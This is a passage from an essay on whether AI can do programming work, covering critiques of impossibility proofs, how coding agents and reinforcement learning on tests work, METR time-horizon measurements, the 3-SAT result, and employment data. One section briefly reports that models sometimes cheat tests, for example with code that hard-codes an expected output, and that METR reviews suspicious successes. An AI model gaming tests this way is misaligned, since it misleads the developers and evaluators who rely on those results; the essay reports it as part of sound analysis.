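4. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and that problem is known to be intractable. So the fast learning method cannot exist.

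The last step rests on a theorem by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, who proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that a problem of this kind is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Because Hirahara's proof uses randomness, it implies that the problem is intractable only if we assume that no fast method, even a randomized one, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies that P ≠ NP. Most experts believe both, but nobody has proved either.

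The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. It was refuted in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof about Dr. Ingenia doesn't use this hypothesis and P versus NP is still open.

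Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources". This conclusion is harder to support because a running time can grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 400, 2ⁿ steps is about 10¹²⁰, while 2^√n is only about a million. At size 10,000, even 2^√n is about 10³⁰. So an engineer can't tell from intractability alone whether the problem sizes that matter are out of reach.

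Soon after the paper appeared, Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out a more serious flaw in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which is that the letter D changes its meaning. D is meant to be the source of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any source that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known in essence since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the sources that no method can learn from.

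Guerzhoy tests the proof by letting D be a source of labelled photographs instead of human behaviour. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would make learning to classify photographs intractable, yet networks learned to classify those in ImageNet, a well-known collection, years ago. The proof would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey.

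Some sources of data seem impossible to learn from. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that turned any sixteen-figure number into another number, and defied anyone to predict its output for new numbers from its earlier outputs. Modern encryption depends on functions like this. Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair their proof by arguing that people can do such calculations too, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people mostly do long calculations on paper, and that learning becomes easier if the data include the intermediate steps. It may become very easy if the data also include Python code for the calculation, and coding agents are trained on a lot of Python code.

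The size limit K also matters. In the hard cases that Hirahara constructed, a label may depend on whether certain bits of the string add up to an odd or an even number. A computer can easily find some rule that fits such data by solving a set of linear equations, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same job. Developers of coding agents don't need the shortest possible program and can usually accept a longer one. Other researchers have shown that some functions are hard to learn even without a size limit, but they had to assume that certain codes are unbreakable, and their functions were also specially constructed.

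Guerzhoy argues from evolution that if no physical process can produce a human-level user of language in a feasible time, then either P = NP or people exist only because of an exponentially unlikely accident. Evolution is a reason to doubt that every route to human-level ability is intractable, though it isn't an exact counterexample because it didn't learn from records of human behaviour as Dr. Ingenia does.

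Even a correct proof would apply only to machines that behave like people. A machine doesn't have to behave like a person to program, just as AlphaZero didn't have to play like a person to win at chess. If a coding agent wrote the booking page in a way no person would, it would fail Dr. Ingenia's test even though patients could still use the page to book appointments.

### What each argument denies to machines

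| Argument | Property denied to machines | Relevance to programming |
|---|---|---|
| Halting and Rice's theorem | A method for answering certain questions about every program | Low. People lack it too, and programmers can choose programs that are easy to check |
| Lucas and Penrose | The ability to see truths that one's own formal system can't prove | None for ordinary software |
| Lovelace's objection | Originality | Some programming needs new methods, and machines have found some |
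| Searle's Chinese Room | Understanding | None for the code, because Searle grants perfect performance |
| Dreyfus on know-how | Skill that follows no explicit rules | High, but trained networks can acquire skills without anyone writing down the rules |
| Jaeger on agency | Goals of one's own | Low. The client supplies the goal |
| Jaeger on relevance | A sense of what matters in a badly defined situation | High. Experiments can show how well agents manage |
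| Landgrebe and Smith | A working model of a complex system such as the brain | Low. A machine can do a programmer's work without predicting the programmer |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | A feasible way to learn human-like behaviour from data | Low. The proof is about arbitrary data, and good code need not be human-like |

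## What AI systems can do in programming by late 2026

Dreyfus doubted that trained networks would recognise the similarities people do, and Jaeger doubted that any algorithm could work out what matters in a badly defined situation. Both doubts are about performance, so experiments can address them. Coding agents are good subjects for such experiments because they often work on software that other people wrote and have to find the relevant parts themselves.

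### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program called a scaffold. The model has learned from huge amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. The scaffold gives it tools and manages the exchange. Suppose the physiotherapist complains that the weekly 10:00 appointments on Sundays have moved to 11:00. An agent might deal with this as follows:

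1. The scaffold sends the model the complaint and a list of commands for searching, reading, editing and running files.
2. The model writes a command that searches the code for anything to do with dates. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's text.
3. The model opens two of the files and finds that the page schedules each weekly appointment exactly 168 hours after the last one. That is wrong when the clocks change.
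4. It writes a test that books 10:00 on the Sundays before and after the change. The scaffold runs the test, which fails.
5. The model changes the code to add one calendar week instead, then runs all the tests. The new one passes, but a test of the reminder emails now fails, because the reminders still add 168 hours. The model reads the error message and corrects that too.
6. When every test passes, the model writes a short summary and stops.

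The model's weights stay the same throughout. The model can correct itself because the error message becomes part of the text it continues.

Catching and repairing mistakes matters a great deal over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and never notices a mistake, it finishes without an error in only 36% of cases (0.95²⁰). If it catches and repairs four mistakes in five, the chance of a lasting error falls to 1% per step, and it finishes without one in 82% of cases (0.99²⁰).

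### Why code is good training material

Tests also help developers train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose it tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each score, so each pass counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to favour what it wrote in the two passing attempts, without anyone having to explain why they worked.

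A computer can run millions of such tests without a person marking the results. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated in the same way in subjects where answers are harder to check.

The method rewards any program that passes the tests, even if the tests fail to catch its errors. For example, a program that always displays "10:00" would pass the Sunday test above. Models do sometimes cheat this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people review suspicious successes before it publishes a score, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

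### From short functions to programming contests

In 2021 OpenAI tested its model Codex on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, according to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 48 studies. Given 100 attempts at each exercise, it solved 70.2% of them at least once. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in simulated programming contests.

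Real software was much harder. SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 problems users had reported in real projects. The model gets the report and the project's code, and must change the code to pass tests it can't see. The best model at the time solved about 2%. By late 2025, the best solved about 80% of a smaller set of 500 that people had checked for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that set because many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests and models had apparently seen some of the answers in training.

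The memorised answers make the final scores hard to interpret, but they can't explain most of the rise, since agents also improved on private tasks. To solve a SWE-bench problem, an agent has to find the few relevant files among hundreds or thousands. By 2025 agents could do this well enough to fix most of the bugs in the benchmark, although Jaeger argued that algorithms cannot judge relevance in this way.

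Programming contests test ingenuity more directly. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and the best human team solved eleven. People stayed ahead a little longer in contests that have no perfect answer, where entrants compete for the best score, for example by finding the shortest delivery routes. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who once worked at OpenAI, won a ten-hour final in Tokyo in July 2025, and the company's system came second. That December an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a shorter contest of the same kind against more than 800 people. In November 2026, METR reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

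These results are strong evidence against Tang's claim that AI will never match human problem-solving. They have little bearing on Brooks's worry about specifications, because contest organisers take care to state exactly what a program must do.

### How long a task agents can finish

Benchmarks like SWE-bench stop being informative once models solve nearly all of their tasks. METR therefore measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. It does not measure how long the system works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

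To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6¾ hours. The average also hides a good deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but among tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

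METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, at 60 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

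This extrapolation is very sensitive to the doubling time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach only about 89 hours in a year. Even the rise from 1 hour to 27 in about 20 months amounts to one doubling every 4.2 months, though the tasks changed in between. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its figures in January 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November. The post's reasoning was that reinforcement learning would by then take up a large share of developers' computing budgets, so they could no longer expand it so quickly.

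Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this guess much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But METR's range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's 27 hours is close to the original guess.

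The ranges are wide because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In January, METR's collection of 228 tasks included 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. A consistent error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

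Equal numbers of doublings in time horizon also don't necessarily mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

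Even with these uncertainties, the figures are evidence against the claim that present methods can't do programming of this kind. The length of the tasks these methods can complete rose from an hour to more than a day in under two years.

### Why real work is harder than the tests

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that an agent can do any three days of a programmer's work. The people METR times are also new to the code. Someone who knows the project would finish sooner, so the same task would count as shorter.

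*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research work. Naam estimates from models' scores on other benchmarks that METR's method would have given the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's figures (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes).

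Part of this gap must come from the comparison itself. Naam's 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, the companies' staff know their own projects, and some research tasks may be impossible for anyone. But it would be surprising if that accounted for a factor of more than 100. Much of the rest probably comes from work whose goals are unclear or whose results are hard to check, which is roughly what Brooks and Naur would have predicted.

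Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities, real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Large programs built by agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how sixteen copies of Claude had written a compiler for the programming language C. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost around $20,000 and could compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code. Backus's team had needed 18 person-years for the Fortran compiler. But Claude could learn from existing compilers, while Backus's team had to invent many of the methods that textbooks now teach.

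Carlini spent much of his effort on tests, and used an existing compiler, GCC, to locate errors. The agents could compile most of Linux with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler to find the files that Claude's compiler got wrong. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before. The programs Claude's compiler produced also ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimizations turned off. The agents had handled much of what Brooks called essential complexity before they had the kind of trouble that Naur's team B had.

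Later agents have handled larger programs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Agents converted its roughly 500,000 lines of code in less than two weeks, while a team of people would normally need many months. The agents had to keep an enormous number of details consistent. But as with Cloudflare's copy of Next.js, they did not have to decide what the program should do, because an existing version already settled that.

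AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In January 2026 Anthropic said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code, and Google said soon afterwards that agents wrote about half of its code, which its engineers then reviewed. The share of lines written by AI doesn't measure how much faster a company works.

METR tried to measure that speed-up at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid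 helping competitors.

### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, AI systems found a faster method for 3-SAT, one of the most heavily studied problems in computer science. The problem is to determine whether *n* true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts joined by "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

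Trying every combination with n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Over several decades, researchers reduced the base from 2. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, gave the record in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ, or about 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been true, no algorithm could have reduced the base below some number greater than 1.

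An internal Claude model refuted the hypothesis on 16 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that, for any base above 1, needs fewer steps than that base to the power *n* once *n* is large enough. The method also counts how many choices of values satisfy the conditions. The model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, while producing about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). A proof checker has verified the result. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper clearer. The site that hosts it labels human understanding of the text as "some parts". An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result.

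Nobody will use OpenAI's version to solve practical problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its faster form tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

The discovery is still strong evidence against Lovelace's objection, at least as people now use it, and against Tang's claim about creativity. It is weaker evidence about the rest of a programmer's work, because the problem can be stated in a few sentences, has no client, and has an answer that a computer can check.

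### Whether agents make experienced programmers faster

The best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programming found that it slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks done with AI had taken 19% longer.

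The result is consistent with Naur's view, since these developers already had a theory of their programs that the tools lacked. METR also found that the developers spent time checking and tidying the AI's output. But the experiment used models with time horizons of around an hour, and its result is weak evidence about newer models or about people working on unfamiliar code.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had been in the earlier trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR also had trouble running the trial, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those may well have been the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.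 In February 2026, it announced that it would change the trial's design.

Other studies differ on the size of the effect and even its direction. Alenezi concludes that the benefits depend strongly on context. The first trial also gives reason to be careful with surveys, since its developers felt 20% faster but were slower.

### Whether other people can maintain the code

Code that passes its tests can still be hard for other programmers to change. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found that none of its changes were ready to use as written. The changes lacked documentation, had too few tests of their own or fell short of the project's standards in other ways.

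In a later study, METR showed 296 AI-written changes to four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in such decisions. So a model that scored 80% on SWE-bench might have satisfied them only about 40% of the time. The changes came from agents of 2024 and 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism.

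*Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability more directly, with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting code without AI and without knowing how it had been written. Extending the AI-assisted code took about as long as extending the rest, and the researchers found no significant difference in quality.

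The two sets of results are compatible, because in Borg's study a person supervised the AI and could reject bad suggestions, while METR's agents worked alone. Together they suggest that early agents lacked something an experienced programmer could still supply. That fits Naur's story of team B, but it doesn't show that later agents must lack the same thing. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of the agents that converted Bun.

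### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

The weakest results come from tasks in which the system has to judge what is worth doing. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as checkable ones.

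Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

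With only 92 pairs, chance will often move a score by five percentage points and occasionally by ten. So even the 60% score is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models may be no worse than the older ones. But the newer models are far better at programming, and there is no sign that this has improved their judgement of research. This supports Paxton's view that agents will take over execution well before they acquire taste, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding what to build is a separate problem.

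Research proposals may be an especially hard case. It can take years to find out whether one was a good idea, and experts often disagree, so developers have little to train a model on. A client's wishes are easier to discover because clients can choose between prototypes. A company with thousands of clients could collect those choices and train its next model on them.

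## Why people may keep a part in software work

If a company trained a model on its clients' choices, the model might learn to guess what clients want better than most programmers can. Some reasons for employing people in software would then disappear, because they depend on what machines can't yet do. Other reasons would remain, such as a law requiring a named engineer to approve the software in a pacemaker, which would apply even if the software were perfect.

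### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that engineers will keep their jobs however good AI becomes. They call software work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. Executing covers designing the program and writing the code. Delivering covers testing, checking, connecting new code to existing systems and maintaining it. They expect engineers to become much like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. Testing and maintaining code are parts of programming, so under their model people would still do some programming as well as the work around it.

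Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more and more decisions. But once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, no firm gains an advantage by making that decision well, so people move on to harder ones. If any clinic can get a sensible cancellation rule from an AI agent, a physiotherapist has to attract patients some other way, perhaps by offering video appointments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this move to harder decisions to continue indefinitely, because software keeps getting more complex.

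This shows that there will always be more decisions, but not that people will make them best. If agents also learned to choose new services well, clinics that followed their advice would do better than clinics that didn't. The argument about deciding therefore depends on a limit to what AI can do, although Narayanan and Kapoor say that capability is not what protects the outer layers.

Their argument about delivering rests mainly on accountability. Societies could insist on accountability through norms, law and policy even if AI became reliable, so the argument does not depend on such a limit.

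They cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, as evidence that people are the bottleneck. With successive generations of AI tools, the number of saved changes to code rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Wladawsky-Berger's report of a steep rise in lines of code and a much smaller rise in releases comes from the same paper. But the figures don't explain why the gains shrink, and Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI is bad at them. Better models could remove those bottlenecks.

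### Layoffs

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has caused hardly any layoffs of software engineers, even where companies say it has. Jack Dorsey, the founder of Block, credited AI when the payments company cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also blamed AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor demanded savings. The press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to its deals with AI companies, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

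Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box for employers to cite "technological innovation or automation". More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had ticked it, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies may under-report AI on the form. A company has reasons to exaggerate AI's role to investors and to play it down to a regulator, so neither kind of statement is very reliable. In a survey they cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs. Firing people is expensive and loses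 their knowledge of the company's systems, and a company can shrink within a few years by hiring fewer people instead.

### Hiring of junior and senior programmers

The number of coding jobs in the United States is still growing, but more slowly than before. The Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) estimate in *AI and Coder Employment* that annual growth has been about three percentage points lower since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been.

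To separate a change in coding from a slump in the industries that employ coders, they calculated how coding employment would have grown if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. If 40% of coders work in an industry that grows by 5% and the rest work in industries that grow by 1%, coding jobs should grow by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6%. If they grow by less, something is affecting coders in particular. The method can't identify the cause, though AI is the obvious candidate.

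In jobs exposed to AI, young workers have fared much worse than experienced ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay did not adjust in the same way.

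These figures cover many occupations besides programming, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, young workers in the most exposed jobs were 18 percentage points behind. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs cut the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cut it to 8, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

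In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed large declines in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among everyone older. In *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (2026), the web developer Laurie Voss estimated from an earlier Stanford chart that employment had fallen about 19% since late 2022 for developers aged 22 to 25 and risen about 14% for those aged 41 to 49. Voss estimates that the youngest group makes up about 8% of developers, so its losses lower the total by about 1.5% and are easy to miss in an average.

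The venture investor SignalFire found that entry-level hiring at twelve large technology companies had fallen about 65% since 2019, according to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026). That comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people have written down and complements knowledge they gain through practice. That would fit Naur's view that the most important knowledge of a program never gets into its documentation. The suggestion also raises a problem for companies that rely on senior engineers to supervise agents. Voss argues that those engineers learned by writing mediocre code and having someone correct it, and few companies now pay beginners to do that.

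### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Whether agents will take over senior developers' work too depends partly on how well they do tasks that have no clear test of success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is their main evidence. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of two agents the research question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for computing. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, clear rejections. The agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their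 most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. A different model repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two cases from one summer can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Better evidence that it is growing comes from TASTE, a test of judging research proposals, where scores stayed flat while AI programming improved greatly. METR did find models improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the gap would still widen if they improved faster on checkable ones.

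Even a wide gap in judgement between people and present AI systems gives companies a reason to employ people only until someone builds a better agent.

### Whether agents will take over review, testing and operation

Voss expects agents to take over much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call delivering. In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), Voss says agents are very good at writing code and mediocre at reviewing, testing, releasing and running it. Voss also says "nothing structural" stops them from learning, but acknowledges that this is an assumption. On one kind of benchmark, the best models' scores at fixing real bugs rose from about 50% to 95% in two years, but they reach only about 59% on the harder benchmarks that replace it.

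Those benchmarks use tests, so they may not show how well AI can do open-ended work. But much of delivering software can also be checked, such as whether the booking page is online and whether a payment arrives. An agent can learn from these results much as it learns from tests, so people seem less likely to keep this layer of work than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

For now, unsupervised agents are risky. Narayanan and Kapoor cite records from developers who volunteered to log their work with agents and so may not be typical. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the saved versions, and code written with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human code. Paxton, however, already thinks that having a person read every line is increasingly a waste of time, and would rather have agents review the code and a person read their report to check that the change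 was worth making.

Voss lists three tasks as "possibly safe": deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software delightful to use. Voss's reason for the first two is mostly not having seen anyone try to automate them, which is weak evidence that nobody can. Willison (2026) quotes a better argument. Each new piece of software requires finding out again what people want, because what a physiotherapist wants reveals little about what a dentist wants. As other development costs fall and people build more software, this work "becomes the whole job". But an agent can interview clients too, so the argument shows what work will remain, but not that people will do it.

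### Responsibility, trust and law

Even if agents eventually do all of this reliably, some clients may still refuse to use them. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify relying on it. People can trust a bad agent, or distrust a good one because they can't follow what it does. Distrust could therefore keep engineers employed after they are no longer technically needed, though probably not for long if the agents' record stays good.

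Responsibility is a more durable reason to keep people involved. If the booking page leaks medical records, patients will want someone to explain what happened, fix the page and pay compensation. An agent could do the first two, but it has no money and a court can't punish it, so a person or a company has to take responsibility for the harm.

The person who answers for software need not be a programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Building owners still have to answer for elevator accidents, but they do so through inspections and insurance, without employing operators or knowing how to design an elevator. A company could answer for its software in a similar way with very few engineers.

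Narayanan and Kapoor think accountable teams need to understand their software deeply. Requiring this would protect many more jobs, but only where laws, insurers or customers do require it. They may well do so for hospital equipment and banks, but probably not for a small clinic's booking page. People also can't inspect everything agents produce, as Aleti and colleagues point out. They propose that developers look instead at evidence that the output is reliable, such as how the agent reached its main decisions and what it was unsure about. If even that becomes a formality, the engineer becomes what Borretti (2026), in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, calls a "human liability crumple zone", someone employed mainly to take the blame.

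### What customers prefer

Borretti argues that people find their own work meaningful but usually want other people's work to be cheap, fast and free of human contact. Borretti prefers Waymo's taxis to Uber because they have no driver, even though they are slower and more expensive. Software users similarly "just want working software" and don't care how elegantly someone built it. Borretti expects software engineering to disappear as a profession if AI overcomes its present limits, such as poor long-term memory and badly organised code.

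In a footnote, Borretti treats a buyer's choice as a weighted sum of each option's scores on price, speed and other qualities, with each weight reflecting how much that quality matters to the buyer. Suppose the physiotherapist gives an agent 10 out of 10 for price and speed and 0 for human contact, and gives a programmer 2 for price, 3 for speed and 10 for contact. If contact has weight *w* and price and speed split the remaining 1 − *w* equally, the agent scores 10(1 − *w*) and the programmer scores 2.5(1 − *w*) + 10*w*. The programmer scores higher only if *w* is more than about 0.43. Few clients would care that much about human contact when buying a booking page, and for someone who feels as Borretti does about taxis, *w* is negative.

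One person's taste in taxis is weak evidence about most people, and some buyers care who made a product. Paxton says that some players hate AI and that its discovery in well-known games causes minor scandals, but thinks no one cares how business software is built. A preference for human work may therefore protect some people who make games, as it protects chess players, but it will do little for programmers who write accounting systems.

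### What the work would pay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to increase demand so much that companies will need more engineers. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can only eat so much. Voss also sees no limit to the demand for software. But if agents can do all the work, companies could meet the extra demand without hiring more people.

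The usual reply is comparative advantage. Simon's point is that even if machines are better at all the work, people can still do the part where the machines' lead is smallest. Suppose that in an hour a person can write 1 specification or 1 small program, and an AI can write 10 specifications or 100 small programs. In the time the AI takes to write a specification, it could write 10 programs, while the person could write only 1. The person should therefore write the specifications. Ten hours of the person's work frees the AI for an hour, enough to write 100 more programs.

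So there is still useful work for the person, but it pays very badly. A client can get 10 specifications from the AI for $2, or $0.20 each, so nobody will pay a person more than $0.20 for an hour spent writing one of the same quality. In general, the most a person can earn per hour is

*p* × *h* / *a*

where *p* is the price of an hour of the AI's time, *h* is what the person produces in an hour and *a* is what the AI produces. If a shortage of chips raised the AI's price to $500 an hour, the person could earn up to $50. If the price fell to $1, the limit would be 10 cents. Nobody can live on that, so people would look for other work, such as treating bad knees.

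A person can earn more by writing better specifications than the AI, but only until the AI's are as good. After that, a client who still pays a person must be paying for something besides the specification. For example, if an insurer charges a clinic $60 more for software that no engineer has signed, an engineer can earn up to $60 for signing it, regardless of who wrote the specification.

Employers have adjusted hiring more than base pay, which suggests that this limit does not yet affect most programmers. AI still can't replace all of their work, and companies take time to reorganise. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs will change radically.

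### Whether these reasons concern the human mind

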